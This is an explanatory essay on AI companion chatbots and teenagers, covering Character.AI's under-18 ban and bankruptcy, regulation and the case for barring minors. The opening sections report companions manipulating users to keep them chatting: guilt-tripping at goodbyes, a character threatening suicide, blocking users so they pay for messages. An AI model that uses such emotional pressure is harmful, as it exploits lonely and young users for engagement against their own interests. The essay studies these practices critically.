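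Other companions used gentler pressure. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments, and she used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns," designs that serve the product's interests by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship.

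They conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. The chats don't always show why the companions wrote what they did. Another user had created the character who threatened suicide, basing him on a mentally ill character from a book. A language model could produce that threat from the character description without anyone at the company intending it, though the company is still responsible for letting the character send it. Not every companion was clingy, either. The Replika that made its user hesitate had also told her it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would always have it.

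*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that more than a third of the apps' replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The adults stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment.

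That multiple can amount to only a few messages, because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. If they averaged 0.2 messages after a neutral farewell, 14 times as many would be 2.8. But three messages can restart a story at midnight, and teenagers who have spent months with a character may find its plea harder to ignore than adults who have just met one.

### How Character.AI shut out minors, then went bankrupt

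On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that limit over the following weeks. The company also introduced a new age-checking system and promised teenagers other ways to use characters, such as making videos and stories. It said questions from regulators were part of the reason. K-12 Dive noted that the company also faced lawsuits from families who alleged that the app had led to their children's suicides or attempted suicides.

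*"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that several users described the ban as "absolute hell," but it still calls the ban necessary. Many teenagers may have evaded it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the app's age rules as weakly enforced and easy to get around with a false birth date, although its evidence that young people still got in is anecdotal.

Researchers do not seem to have studied how the ban affected the teenagers it shut out. They could have compared users just under 18 with users who had just turned 18, before and after November 2025. The two groups are nearly the same age, but only the younger one lost its characters. If the younger users' sleep or loneliness changed more, the ban would be a likely cause.

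Researchers would have needed to recruit Character.AI users, not teenagers in general. Suppose 8% of teenagers use chatbots romantically, half of those use Character.AI, and losing it changes their loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations. The average for all teenagers would change by only 0.012 standard deviations, which is too small for almost any survey to detect.

A year later, the service nearly shut down. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. According to the chief executive's court declaration, reported by 404 Media and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, and its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. Legal costs contributed, but running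 the chatbots was expensive anyway. Adult users then waited seven weeks to learn whether they would lose their characters.

On December 2, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of its platform, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of the company's intellectual property. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the service running, and adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move with it. The sale still needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

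The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This keeps teenagers' private conversations from a company they never chose. The states had pressed for such protections. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard sale contract left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia.

But because of the promise, a 17-year-old who was waiting to turn 18 so she could return to a character may find it gone. The promise may also not cover a user who wrote to a character at 16 and has since turned 18. If she now counts as an adult, the buyer could receive what she wrote as a minor.

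### What the rules require

Most rules on companion chatbots restrict how companies treat minors but don't forbid romance. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law doesn't forbid romantic scenes, such as two characters kissing in a story. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could amount to a ban on minors' use of such products.

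The proposed federal GUARD Act would go much further by requiring companies to verify users' ages and forbidding them to offer AI companions to minors. It would also make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on October 28, 2025, the day before Character.AI announced its own restriction.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. This inquiry gathers information and doesn't itself change what companies may do.

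Other countries have concentrated on different risks. Italy's data-protection regulator barred Replika in 2023 because the app did not verify ages and might expose children to sexual comments, Scientific American reports. The app later returned. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots that can produce sexual material to keep it from children, including by checking ages. Draft rules published by China's internet regulator in December 2025 would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use AI for emotional companionship. They would also forbid companies from obstructing users who want to leave, the problem Chen and Hiniker found.

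The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it doesn't set a minimum age for AI companions. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 unless parents consent.

Meta's case shows why regulators may not want to rely on companies' own rules. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages, which it called erroneous. It then said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version. Meta completely changed its policy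 in about five months, and it could change it again without outside approval.

### The case for barring minors

Common Sense Media rates Character.AI, Replika and similar platforms "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18, as Robb's slides note. The argument for barring minors from romantic roleplay needs four premises:

1. Romantic roleplay with a chatbot harms minors or wrongs them.
2. Companies can't prevent this by changing the design.
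3. Minors lose less by being shut out than by staying.
4. Age checks work well enough to keep them out.

Harm is hard to establish because no study has followed minors through romantic roleplay and measured its effects. But a company can wrong a child without causing measurable harm. A man who sends sexual messages to a 14-year-old girl does something wrong even if she feels fine, and so does a company that sells her the same messages from a chatbot character.

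Sexual roleplay with a chatbot differs from a novel with sexual scenes, which a 14-year-old can borrow from a library. The chatbot addresses her directly, adapts to what she writes and can carry on after she has asked it to stop, and its company can earn more the longer she stays in the scene. These differences are a strong argument against sexual roleplay with minors, but they give much less reason to forbid the scene in which Theo shares his umbrella. An affectionate story may also wrong a teenager if the character pleads with her to stay so that the company can sell more messages, but the company can remove the plea and keep the rest of the story.

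Supporters of a bar doubt that companies can do this reliably. Even a filter that misses only one sexual message in every 1,000 replies would let through about three a month to a teenager who receives 100 replies a night. Companies also have little reason to remove features that keep users chatting. But a bar on companion apps would also have gaps, because a teenager could still ask a general assistant to play Theo.

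A bar would deny a 13-year-old who has never opened the app a possible source of comfort and creativity, while Mara would lose her existing relationship with Theo. Evidence from Replika and Soulmate suggests that this loss could be very painful, but most of that evidence covers only the first days or weeks. A bar could still be better for her over several years, particularly if she saw friends in the time she had spent on the app. Lawmakers could reduce the harm by closing the app to new minors first and giving those already using it longer to leave.

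Age checks can miss minors and wrongly flag adults. Suppose an app has a million users, 10% of them minors. A check that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would miss 10,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults. A third of the people flagged would be adults, who would then have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document or a face scan. Many people would accept this for an app that sells sexual content, but it is harder to justify for every chatbot that can write a love story.

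Some teenagers will also move to apps with no checks or filters. Suppose an app shuts out 100 teenagers, of whom 70 stop and 30 go elsewhere. The total risk falls by a tenth if the new app is three times as risky, but rises by a fifth if it is four times as risky. A ban therefore works best when it covers the apps that teenagers would turn to next, which are often small and based abroad.

The argument for barring minors is much stronger for sexual roleplay than for affectionate stories. Selling sexual roleplay to minors is wrong in itself, and minors have no good claim to it. Barring them from all romantic roleplay requires evidence about harm and displacement that nobody has yet collected.

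### What teenagers object to, and the alternatives

Many of the objections Namvarpour and colleagues found came from users who accepted that minors need some protection. One user wrote that teenagers mostly turn to these apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard times, not for sexual content. Another proposed sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. A third had used an app to manage their mental health and could no longer do so because they were a minor. Someone else quit when a platform asked for a face scan, fearing that hackers might steal it.

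A teenager who depends on an app isn't an impartial judge of whether to keep it. But the point about creativity has some support. In Childmags' *How do teens really use AI companions?*, researchers who studied young people's use of AI argue that Character.AI's ban also ended playful and expressive experiments.

Removing sexual content would answer the strongest objection to letting minors stay. Replika's experience suggests that companies should do this before teenagers bond with a character, because adding a filter later can change how the character behaves in ordinary scenes. The filter would also have to distinguish a first kiss from a sexual scene, which it will sometimes get wrong. With minors, it should block scenes it is unsure about.

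Time limits are easier to enforce but less precise. A two-hour daily limit would take an hour each from Mara and Jonas, the boy who sleeps five hours a night and can't stop chatting. She doesn't need the limit, and he could still spend his two hours between one and three in the morning. Closing the app to minors at eleven at night would protect his sleep better, although it would also remove the comfort some teenagers seek when everyone else is in bed.

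Gradual endings would help most if a company or lawmakers decide to bar minors anyway. One design in *"Death" of a Chatbot* is a companion that tells the user from the start that their time together will end. When she has made progress with people, such as contacting a friend despite her anxiety, it invites her to finish the story and look back on what she has learned. Nobody has tested whether this reduces grief. A lonely teenager may also take the invitation as a rejection, and she may not have a friend to contact.

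A simpler version would avoid much of that risk. Character.AI gave its teenage users 27 days' notice, but a company could give three months, stop the character from pleading, let users download their chats, and tell them clearly whether the character will still be there when they turn 18. Mara could then choose the last scene herself, perhaps one in which Theo leaves to study birds.
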